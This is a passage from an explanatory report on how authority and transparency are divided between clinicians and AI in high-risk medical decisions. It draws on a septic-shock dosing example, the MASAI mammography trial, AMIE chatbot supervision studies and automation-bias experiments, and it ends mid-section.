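# Human authority and AI transparency in high-risk clinical decisions

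## What counts as a high-risk decision, and what do authority and transparency mean here?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations for a decision about care. It dates from the 1980s, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), and clinicians now use it mostly through the electronic patient record. By 2017 more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics in the United States had electronic records with some form of it, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, 2019). Much of this software handles routine tasks, but some of it informs decisions about doses and urgent treatments, where an error can kill. For those decisions, a hospital has to settle whether the clinician or the software decides, and how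 much of the basis for the software's output the clinician should see.

The simplest programs apply fixed rules. When a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the program matches the two entries and shows a warning. NHS England's *Supporting clinical decisions with health information technology*, a guide for people introducing such systems, includes examples of allergy alerts in the prescribing systems of hospitals in Gateshead and in North Tees and Hartlepool.

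Deterioration predictors instead use statistics to combine vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a score for how likely a patient is to get worse. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a programme in which a high score led a nurse and a physician to meet briefly to discuss the patient. Among patients near the score's threshold, escalations of care fell by 10.4 percentage points. The review also covers a randomised study of a septic-shock alert, in which the main measure of early treatment barely differed between groups (39.0% against 38.9%). The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but they suggest that a prediction does not necessarily change treatment.

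Image readers interpret scans and photographs. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and a general practitioner can refer a patient on a positive result without interpreting the picture. Language models are newer, and some draft or check clinical notes. *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 interview study, concerns software that listens to clinicians talking and drafts the note. One senior doctor thought such a scribe could turn the team's discussion into a clear assessment and plan, which is more than clerical work. A model that checks notes reviews the finished text and flags problems, such as a plan to continue a drug that the morning's kidney results rule out.

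### What makes a task high-risk

A high-risk task is a clinical task in which a wrong decision can cause death or serious, hard-to-reverse injury. The label belongs to the task and not to the software, since one prescribing program can suggest a cheaper medicine and warn of a fatal interaction within the same minute. (Regulators also have a legal category of "high-risk AI system", whose boundaries are different.)

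Whether a task is high-risk depends on how severe and how reversible the harm from a mistake would be. The danger in practice also depends on how much time the clinician has and whether anyone would notice a mistake before it caused harm. Gateshead's system also prompts prescribers towards the most cost-effective drug, which NHS England credits with saving £72,500 a year. A bad prompt of that kind usually wastes some money, and someone can switch the drug back the next day. A reminder to order clot prevention after a joint replacement, one of AHRQ's examples, is more serious, because a clot can travel to the lungs and kill. But it is a routine reminder, and the missing order stays visible on the drug chart, where a nurse, a pharmacist or staff on the next ward round will often have hours to spot it.

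A vasopressor dose in septic shock has very little of that slack. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026), gives figures of about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Clinicians respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, usually norepinephrine first, which tighten the blood vessels within minutes. Too small a dose leaves the kidneys, gut and brain short of blood. Too large a dose can disturb the heart's rhythm or cut off circulation to the fingers and bowel, where tissue that dies does not recover.

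Errors are also hard to detect, because a wrong dose can produce a blood pressure that looks fine on the monitor when the patient needed fluid. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 case study of AI information in sepsis treatment, notes that some treatment strategies are associated with lower mortality, but that clinicians can't necessarily tell at the time which choice is better.

The guidelines don't settle it either. The 2026 edition keeps a target of at least 65 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, according to a summary in ICU Management & Practice (2026). For older patients, the target is lower, at 60 to 65 mmHg, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*. The guidelines now only conditionally suggest norepinephrine over vasopressin, another vasopressor,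 and base this on low-certainty evidence, according to a summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine.

### A septic patient at two in the morning

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman is in intensive care with pneumonia and septic shock. She is receiving norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her blood pressure is 88 over 49, and her mean pressure (the lower figure plus a third of the gap) has fallen from 70 to about 62 in three minutes. A decision-support program recommends doubling the norepinephrine to 0.20.

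Whether that is good advice depends partly on the target. Her blood pressure is too low if the target is 65, but within range if it is 60 to 65. The fall looks alarming either way. However, the nurse has just changed the syringe in the pump, which briefly stopped the drug, and nobody has recorded this. Her pressure would probably recover by itself.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, sorts programs for decisions like this one into three groups: those that forecast how much fluid a patient will need, those that estimate whether fluid would help, and those that learn a whole sequence of treatment decisions. Reinforcement learning belongs to the last group. The program learns a policy, a rule that selects an action for each patient state based on cumulative benefit over time rather than immediate effect. *Reinforcement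 Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which applies the method to low blood pressure during surgery rather than to sepsis, argues that it suits problems where no one agrees on the best treatment. That may be true, but the same lack of agreement leaves clinicians without an accepted answer against which to check the recommended dose.

How much of the work the software does is a separate matter from how it learned to do it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages:

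- gathering information, where software collects the patient's pressure, urine output, laboratory results and pump settings;
- analysing it, where software works out what the data imply, as when a model in the sepsis review predicted the next day's fluid needs with 77.8% accuracy, using data on 3,014 patients on vasopressors;
- choosing, where software offers a dose or picks one;
- acting, where software changes the pump rate itself.

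Automated systems have already acted in patient care. *Personalized pulse wave propagation modeling to improve vasopressor dosing management* describes a controller that adjusts vasopressors automatically to hold a pressure target, and a randomised trial that used it to give norepinephrine to 18 patients with severe brain injury. The trial was small and studied a different condition.

A designer can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, gives the example of an ambulance call centre. Software there might record the call, flag a possible cardiac arrest and suggest a priority, which the call handler accepts or rejects. This changes the handler's job. Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers should choose the stages carefully because automation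 alters human work as well as replacing some of it. In the septic patient's case, the doctor used to work out a dose but now judges one already on the screen, which is a different skill.

### Who decides, who answers and who pays

Suppose the unit has its resident, the junior doctor on the night shift, manage this patient's blood pressure, but lets only the consultant, who is at home, approve doubling the dose. The resident reads the recommendation and calls the consultant without asking the nurse about the pump. The consultant hears the blood pressure and the proposed dose, and agrees. The flow of the drug recovers just as the rate doubles. The patient's blood pressure shoots up, her heart goes into a dangerous rhythm, and she survives with permanent damage.

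Decision authority is the recognised power to decide what happens to the patient, including the power to overrule the other party. In this case, the consultant had that authority. Responsibility means having the task of getting a decision right and being fairly open to praise or blame for it. Here it fell mainly on the resident, who was standing next to the pump. The consultant probably should have asked more questions, and responsibility can be shared, though the final say usually can't.

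Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, and why, to people entitled to ask. At the hospital's inquiry, this duty falls on the head of the unit, who brought in the software and wrote the night-time rule. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. In many countries it would fall on the hospital as employer, even though the hospital as an institution made no decision about this patient.

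People away from the bedside also share responsibility. NHS England's guide refers to two safety standards that require the manufacturer and the hospital each to identify hazards, list them in a log and reduce them. A clinical safety officer must also sign off the safety case. If neither log mentions syringe changes, part of the fault predates the night shift. CIEHF similarly counts designers, developers, managers and regulators among those who share responsibility for how a healthcare system performs.

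The case also shows how human oversight can be formally in place but fail in practice. Oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and has the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it. The consultant had the power but lacked the knowledge, which the resident could have gained by asking one question. The resident, however, could not approve the dose.

### What the clinician grasps, and what the software makes available

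Both doctors lacked what is usually called situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats it as a basis for decisions in fast-changing settings and describes three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts: a pressure of 62, the pump rate, the new syringe. Comprehension is putting those facts together and recognizing that the pressure fell because of a gap in the drug supply, not a worsening infection. Projection is anticipating what comes next, in this case a recovery within minutes on the old dose and an overshoot on the new one. The resident perceived the pressure but missed the syringe, and the later errors followed logically from that.

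Software depends on its inputs in much the same way. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019), in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, discuss an automatic infusion pump in a patient receiving other drugs. If nobody documents those drugs where the pump can read them, its calculations leave them out. The researchers thought the results could be catastrophic.

Transparency means that the user can find out what the AI is doing, on what basis, with how much confidence, and where it is known to fail. Some of this information is about the system and stays the same for every patient, such as its intended use, the population its developers tested it on and its known failures. For example, the training material could state that the program assumes uninterrupted infusions. The rest is about the case and covers the basis for this recommendation, the confidence behind it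 and its expected effect. For the septic patient, a display could show that the advice is based on a drop of 8 mmHg in three minutes and that the program predicts a mean pressure of 72 on the new dose. An explanation of why the AI gave this output for this patient is one form of transparency about the case. NHS England in effect asks for both kinds of transparency, saying that users should be aware of a system's purpose and limitations and that its recommendations should link to relevant explanations or evidence.

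Transparency about an individual result and transparency about the system cannot replace each other. A stated confidence of 90% is of little use if the developers never tested the program on patients in their late seventies. CIEHF cites an independent check of a widely used sepsis prediction model, which found it significantly less accurate than the internal validation had suggested. No display about an individual patient would have revealed that. Transparency about the system is limited to the failures people have found. An early evaluation found a Google Health program for diabetic eye disease as accurate as specialists. When clinics in Thailand adopted it, researchers observing them learned that it rejected many photographs as too poor in quality, including ones that human readers could interpret.

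Making software more transparent does not necessarily improve situation awareness, which is a state of the clinician's mind rather than a property of what the software offers. Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on what people can take in, and reading an extra panel of figures at two in the morning uses both.

### Automation bias and the wider list of problems

The resident's failure to ask about the pump is also an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including missing what the system did not flag. Doubling the dose was an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. An error of omission is a failure to act because no alert appeared. Sujan and colleagues give the example of a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose engine failed near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting the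 pilots, who noticed the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into a dive.

Experiments have found similar errors among clinicians using decision support. The opposite error is undue rejection of AI recommendations, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls "algorithmic aversion." The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. CIEHF cautions against simply blaming automation bias after an accident, because hindsight makes the missed check look obvious. In its white paper, CIEHF considers it more productive to ask how the design allowed people and automation to become poorly coordinated.

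In 2019, when most studies of clinical AI still compared an algorithm with doctors on one narrow task, Sujan and colleagues listed five problems: automation bias, the effect on human performance, situation awareness, contact with patients, and handover. Radiographers who see only the images that an AI selects for them may lose some of their expertise, and patients might see less of their nurses if the nurses spend their shifts supervising machines. Handover is difficult to time. An automatic insulin pump that is failing to hold a patient's blood sugar steady should alert a nurse while there is still time to act, but an early alarm may be a false one. It is also unclear whether the pump should report only that it can't keep control, or its earlier adjustments as well.

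The list is more an argument than a finding. It relies mainly on aviation and self-driving cars, with a handful of healthcare studies, and doesn't show how often each problem occurs on a ward. It has remained a reasonably good guide to the problems. CIEHF's white paper, which Sujan led, kept most of it and added workload, explanation and trust, training, and ethics. Sujan, Pool and Salmon followed with *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (2022). Workload was a sensible addition. The white paper cites a study of a US emergency department which estimated that a physician might make 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift, and reading an AI program's recommendations would add to that work.

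## How can a medical decision be divided between a clinician and an AI?

A hospital that adds AI to a clinical decision has to settle whether the clinician or the AI reviews the case first, which of them can act without waiting for the other, and which one prevails if they disagree. Six arrangements cover most of what hospitals use or researchers have tried.

| Arrangement | Who gets the case first | Who can act alone | Who can overrule |
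|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | Clinician and AI, separately | Neither, if they disagree | Clinicians, at a joint review |
| AI checks a finished decision | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician, by dismissing the warning |
| AI sorts cases by risk | AI | AI on the sorting, clinician on the patient | Clinician, for the cases that reach one |
| AI drafts, clinician signs off | AI | Clinician | Clinician |
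| AI acts within set limits | AI, after a clinician sets the limits | AI, inside the limits | Clinician, by taking over or changing the limits |
| AI acts alone | AI | AI | Nobody case by case, though the hospital can switch it off |

Breast screening is well suited to using AI as a second reader, because European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. Karin Dembrower's team at the Karolinska Institute found that AI with one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives, AuntMinnie reported. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes two prospective studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, in which adding AI raised cancer detection by 4–5% over ordinary double reading. A second reader is most useful when it is independent, so the AI may add less if the radiologist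 knows its answer before looking at the mammogram.

An AI that checks finished decisions avoids this problem, since the clinician decides first. AI Consult, a language-model program tested in Kenyan clinics, works roughly this way. But *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that advice can be superfluous if it appears after the doctor has entered the order.

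When software sorts patients, it changes which cases get attention and how much. Its errors are hard to notice because a clinician may never look closely at a patient it placed at the bottom of the list. When software drafts, a clinician looks at every case, but reviews what the software has already written. K Health, a virtual clinic, has a chatbot interview patients and propose diagnoses and treatments, and a licensed clinician must review any prescription. Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, replies to patients directly, while a general practitioner rates each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems and argues that this kind of live supervision is limited by the number of clinicians available.

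When an AI can act within limits, the clinician makes decisions earlier. With an automatic vasopressor controller, for example, the clinician chooses a target blood pressure and perhaps a maximum dose, and the controller makes many small adjustments to the dose. Regulators also let a few systems act without a person reviewing each case, so people supervise them through audits and by tracking error rates.

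### The septic patient, stage by stage

The case of the 78-year-old woman with septic shock shows how the division between clinician and AI changes as software takes on more of Parasuraman's four stages. The unrecorded syringe change has lowered her blood pressure.

If the software only gathers her data on one screen and the resident does all of the interpretation, the resident saves time but has less reason to walk round the bed, where the new syringe is in plain view. The easiest way to prevent the error is probably to have the pump log its own interruptions, so that the missing fact is on the screen too.

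If the software also analyses the data, it might label the fall as worsening shock. The resident can still reject that explanation, but has to think of another one instead of starting with an open question.

Once the software also chooses a dose, the resident has to judge whether 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute is reasonable. For worsening shock it may well be, so a competent doctor could check the dose carefully and still miss the mistake. Sivaraman and colleagues note that clinicians may follow only parts of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. The resident might agree to raise the dose, but only to 0.12, and then reassess. The same researchers report that AI treatment recommendations in their earlier study of intensive care clinicians largely differed from what the clinicians expected.

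At the last stage, the software changes the pump rate itself, and the resident can only interrupt it. If it doubles the dose at once, it may harm the patient before anyone reaches the bed. If the unit instead limits each change to 0.02, with five minutes between changes, the software raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.12, then lowers it once the flow from the new syringe recovers and the pressure rises. (These numbers are illustrative, not a clinical protocol.) The patient receives 20% too much for a few minutes, whereas following the advice that two doctors approved gave her 100% too much.

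Tight limits on an automatic action can protect a patient better than a human's hurried approval of a large one, so more automation is not always more dangerous. But in a real collapse, steps of 0.02 would be far too slow, and the unit would need some way to bring in a clinician quickly.

### Mammography: the best-tested division

The Swedish randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested letting AI decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. A program called Transpara scored every examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a second radiologist would be most useful for examinations scoring 10 because, in earlier studies with the same version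 of the program, that group contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening had detected.

The radiologists could see the score. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were instructed to read the image without the marks first and then turn them on. They were also instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist reading alone could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, so the software's decision to skip the second reading could be overridden, but only if the first reader had a doubt.

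Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the longer follow-up.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
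|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was 29% higher with AI, and the reading workload was 44.2% lower. The workload fell because the standard arrangement gives everybody a second reading, whereas with AI only the 3,800 women who received the software's top score, about 7% of the group, routinely needed one.

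The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if it raised the rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20% but doesn't establish a benefit.

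The gain in sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so screening found 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the other. Roughly two-thirds of the difference comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light more than two years later, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, which is reassuring. However, they found nine more intermediate-grade in situ cancers and acknowledge that these could add to overdiagnosis.

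The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. The low recall rate does show that the radiologists weren't simply obeying, and false positives hardly rose, but this doesn't establish that each decision not to recall was correct.

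The trial tested the sorting, scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. The researchers showed readers the scores hoping to make them more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. At least one radiologist looked at every image. Still, no other division of a high-risk task in this report has evidence of this quality. Gommers presents this division as a way to free radiologists for other work, according to AJMC (2026).

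### A chatbot that may not give advice

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues built a "guardrailed" version that could take a history but not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. A separate component screened every reply for such advice and could rewrite a reply up to three times. After the interview, the system wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician read the note beside the full transcript, made any necessary edits, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

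The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had done each interview.

The supervisors accepted AMIE's messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios and the physicians' in 80%. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and assistants. AMIE kept to the ban on advice in 90% of its interviews, and the physicians did so in 71.7%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in withholding advice and do not normally work by text chat. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians' performance.

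Supervising AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The supervisors' edits did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% in which they made them worse, though supervisors and independent raters may just have disagreed about what a good note looks like. The supervisors did consistently correct invented or misremembered details, which can matter a good deal. In one case, AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Supervisors had full authority over the draft but could not easily find out what it was missing, and they complained in interviews that they had too little freedom to contact the patient. They also found signing off tiring.

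*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a clinical follow-up, tested a different arrangement in which 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. None needed stopping, but the supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, once to make clear when the patient should seek emergency care.

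The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top of it in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found AMIE's and the physicians' management plans similarly safe and appropriate, but judged the physicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. The doctors who made the diagnoses had also been able to read AMIE's list, which could have biased them towards its suggestions, though in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read it. Because a physician watched throughout, the arrangement saved no supervision time. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a larger randomised study, with the US provider Included Health, as still under way.

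### A framework for delegating to generative AI

Most tasks have no trial like MASAI, so hospitals have to use judgment to divide them between clinicians and AI. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a framework of "shared authority" for this. In one of its cases, a generative AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a cancer patient with declining kidney function. The dose looks plausible but may not account for the hospital's own protocol, recent dose changes or the trend in the laboratory results. The paper's concern is who may decide, who must check and who signs.

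They would have the hospital break each workflow into small tasks and give each task a tier:

- Tier 0 covers final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, choice of treatment and withholding urgent care. The AI may supply information or options, and a physician decides and attests to the decision.
- Tier 1 covers drafting notes and summarising records, which a clinician checks before using.
- Tier 2 covers preliminary lists of diagnoses and warnings about drug interactions or kidney function. The clinician must reason independently and then accept, change or reject the output.
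- Tier 3 covers scheduling, monitoring reminders and low-risk triage, where the AI may start predefined steps and the hospital audits them afterwards.

The cancer patient's dose therefore falls under two tiers. The AI can flag that her kidneys may not clear the drug (tier 2), but it can't set the dose (tier 0). For a dose change like hers, the physician would also bring in a pharmacist, a nurse or another specialist. A task moves to a more restrictive tier if the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete.

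"Shared authority" is a slightly misleading name, because Pan and colleagues state that AI outputs carry no clinical authority of their own. The clinician and the AI mostly share the work, while people keep the authority. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is a proposal without prospective evidence, and they expect that too many checks would cause delays and alert fatigue.

MASAI doesn't fit neatly into the tiers. The software followed a fixed protocol to choose between one reader and two, which resembles tier 3. But the example given for that tier is sorting stable outpatient referrals, and a missed cancer can kill. A hospital that read the tiers strictly might have refused an arrangement that a large trial has since supported. The tiers are meant to be adapted locally, so this doesn't invalidate them, but it suggests that good outcome data should take precedence over them.

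### Do the criteria hold up?

Behind assignments like these are a handful of criteria, and the cases above give some idea of how well each one works.

One way to divide a medical decision is by relative accuracy, letting whoever is right more often decide. Accuracy varies within a single consultation, which is a reason to divide the consultation into parts. In the Boston clinic, AMIE and the physicians were about equal on diagnosis, while the physicians were better at practical plans. Relative accuracy can't determine who should choose the septic patient's dose, because there is no agreed right dose. Hospitals also most need to know how well the clinician and AI perform together, which their separate accuracy may not predict.

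Sign-off makes sense only if reviewing a draft is quicker than doing the work, as it was for guardrailed AMIE, and only if the patient can wait for the review. Pan and colleagues count time pressure as a reason to keep a task with the physician. A rushed decision does leave no time to catch an error, but time pressure is also the best argument for automation, because a controller can respond to falling blood pressure before a doctor reaches the bed. A hospital can't use time pressure to choose between the two unless it also knows how much harm a wrong automatic action could do before a doctor arrives.

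That depends on reversibility, which I think does more work than the others.

A small change in norepinephrine wears off within minutes, while a chemotherapy dose can't be taken back once given. Reversibility can also differ between the two possible errors in a case. A needless recall after a mammogram causes anxiety and further tests, but a missed cancer may be fatal. This supports letting software add a reading freely while being much more careful about letting it remove the last human reading.

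An AI's accuracy matters less when a decision depends on the patient's values. Whether a frail 78-year-old should stay on intensive treatment depends partly on what she would accept for a chance of survival. Pan and colleagues hold that authority in such decisions ultimately rests with the patient, and that the physician is responsible for explaining the options. An AI that predicted her chances better than any doctor would still have no authority to choose for her.

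The clinician may also have information that the AI lacks. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, while the software scored only the images. The software in the syringe case also lacked information about the syringe change. However, this criterion justifies human control only if the clinician has the information and uses it, and the consultant at home did not know about the change either. Sometimes it is better to give the AI the missing information.

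For the septic patient, the criteria together favour letting the AI take at most small steps on its own, with a person at the bedside approving anything larger. This is a reasonable inference from the case, but no trial has tested using the criteria to divide decisions.

### When the AI and the clinician do different tasks

Sivaraman and colleagues object that researchers usually study these divisions as if the AI and the clinician were doing the same task. A typical experiment gives a clinician a case and an AI answer, and measures whether the clinician trusts the answer, accepts it and gets the case right. In a hospital their tasks often differ. The AI may predict one risk, while the clinician has to decide on tests, treatment, follow-up and what to tell the family.

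Their position paper describes several ways such experiments can mislead. Clinicians can rely on part of a recommendation. The AI may appear at a different point in real work than in the study. Its output may also be useful for something other than the decision, such as explaining a plan to a colleague. Even a wrong diagnosis might prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient.

The last point is plausible, but it needs evidence. Wrong advice can also lead to needless tests or delay the right treatment, and the paper gives no figures on which happens more often. It calls for studies that place the AI in realistic work and measure what the clinician is trying to achieve, without abandoning measures of trust and reliance altogether.

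The objection mostly doesn't apply to MASAI, which counted cancers and readings across the whole arrangement and didn't score radiologists on agreement with the software. It applies more to the guardrailed AMIE study, whose supervisors worked outside any real clinic, couldn't examine or question the patient, and had their edits judged against a scripted diagnosis. For dosing advice in intensive care, the choice of measure could reverse the conclusion. If the resident distrusts the recommended 0.20, goes to the bedside to see what is wrong and finds the new syringe, an acceptance study would record a rejected recommendation, even though it prompted the check.

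## Do clinicians with the final say catch the AI's errors?

In most of these arrangements, a clinician can overrule the AI. This protects patients only if the clinician does so in the right cases, which simple arithmetic shows is hard.

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. The AI recommends one answer and the clinician accepts or rejects it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *r* the probability that the clinician accepts right advice, and *w* the probability that the clinician accepts wrong advice. The final decision is right if the AI is right and the clinician accepts, or if the AI is wrong and the clinician rejects (with only two answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one). So the pair is right with probability

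a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Without the clinician, the probability would be *a*. The veto therefore helps only if

(1 − a)(1 − w) > a(1 − r).

The left side is the share of cases in which the clinician catches an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the clinician replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the clinician accepts 95% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors and the clinician catches 40 of them. But the clinician also rejects 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, so the pair gets 895 cases right, five fewer than the AI alone. A clinician can therefore catch 40% of the AI's errors, rarely reject good advice, and still make results slightly worse overall. If the clinician accepts only 40% of the wrong advice, the clinician catches 60 errors and the pair gets 915 cases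 right, 15 more than the AI alone.

The condition is equivalent to (1 − w)/(1 − r) > a/(1 − a). The clinician has to be more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, by a factor larger than the AI's odds of being right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that factor has to be more than nine. It is eight for the clinician in the first example, which isn't quite enough, and twelve in the second, which is.

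The formula counts every error as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the 40 errors the clinician caught were missed cancers and the 45 new ones were needless recalls, the veto would be well worth having. The formula also assumes there are only two possible answers. A resident who rejects a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 still has to find the right dose. For decisions like that, the arithmetic still works if *r* is the chance that the final decision is right after right advice, and *w* is the chance that it is wrong after wrong advice.

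The physicians who supervised the guardrailed AMIE chatbot seem not to have improved on its work, at least in diagnosis, where their edits made the result worse more often than better.

### Planted errors

Hospitals rarely know their clinicians' *w*. The most direct way to measure it is to give clinicians advice that researchers know is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences did this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025, published in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

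The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and read recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

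Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

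These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the sound half, they got about 62% of the flawed cases right. In the formula, *w* is then about 0.38 and *r* about 0.905, so physicians like these would improve on an AI only if it were right less than about 87% of the time. This rough estimate is based on 44 people and includes cases in which the physician never looked at the advice.

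The trial had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point gap was harm from the planted errors. The comparison group was offered a correct answer in every case, and that help may account for part of the gap. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable, which must refer to odds unless baseline accuracy was below 10%.

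Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect among radiologists in 2023, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories they use to report how suspicious an image is. They believed a new AI product was making suggestions, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. To build the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

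| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy of the pair, if the AI alone is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the veto formula to the experiment's own error rate, 12 in 40. Only the very experienced readers would have improved on the simulated AI, by about one percentage point. The less experienced readers followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the right ones. A program that was wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product, though, and readers who found that out in practice might become more suspicious of it.

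### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. For example, a referral letter with a confident but wrong diagnosis of acid reflux for a patient's chest pain might mislead an emergency doctor as much as a chatbot could. If they are right, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured.

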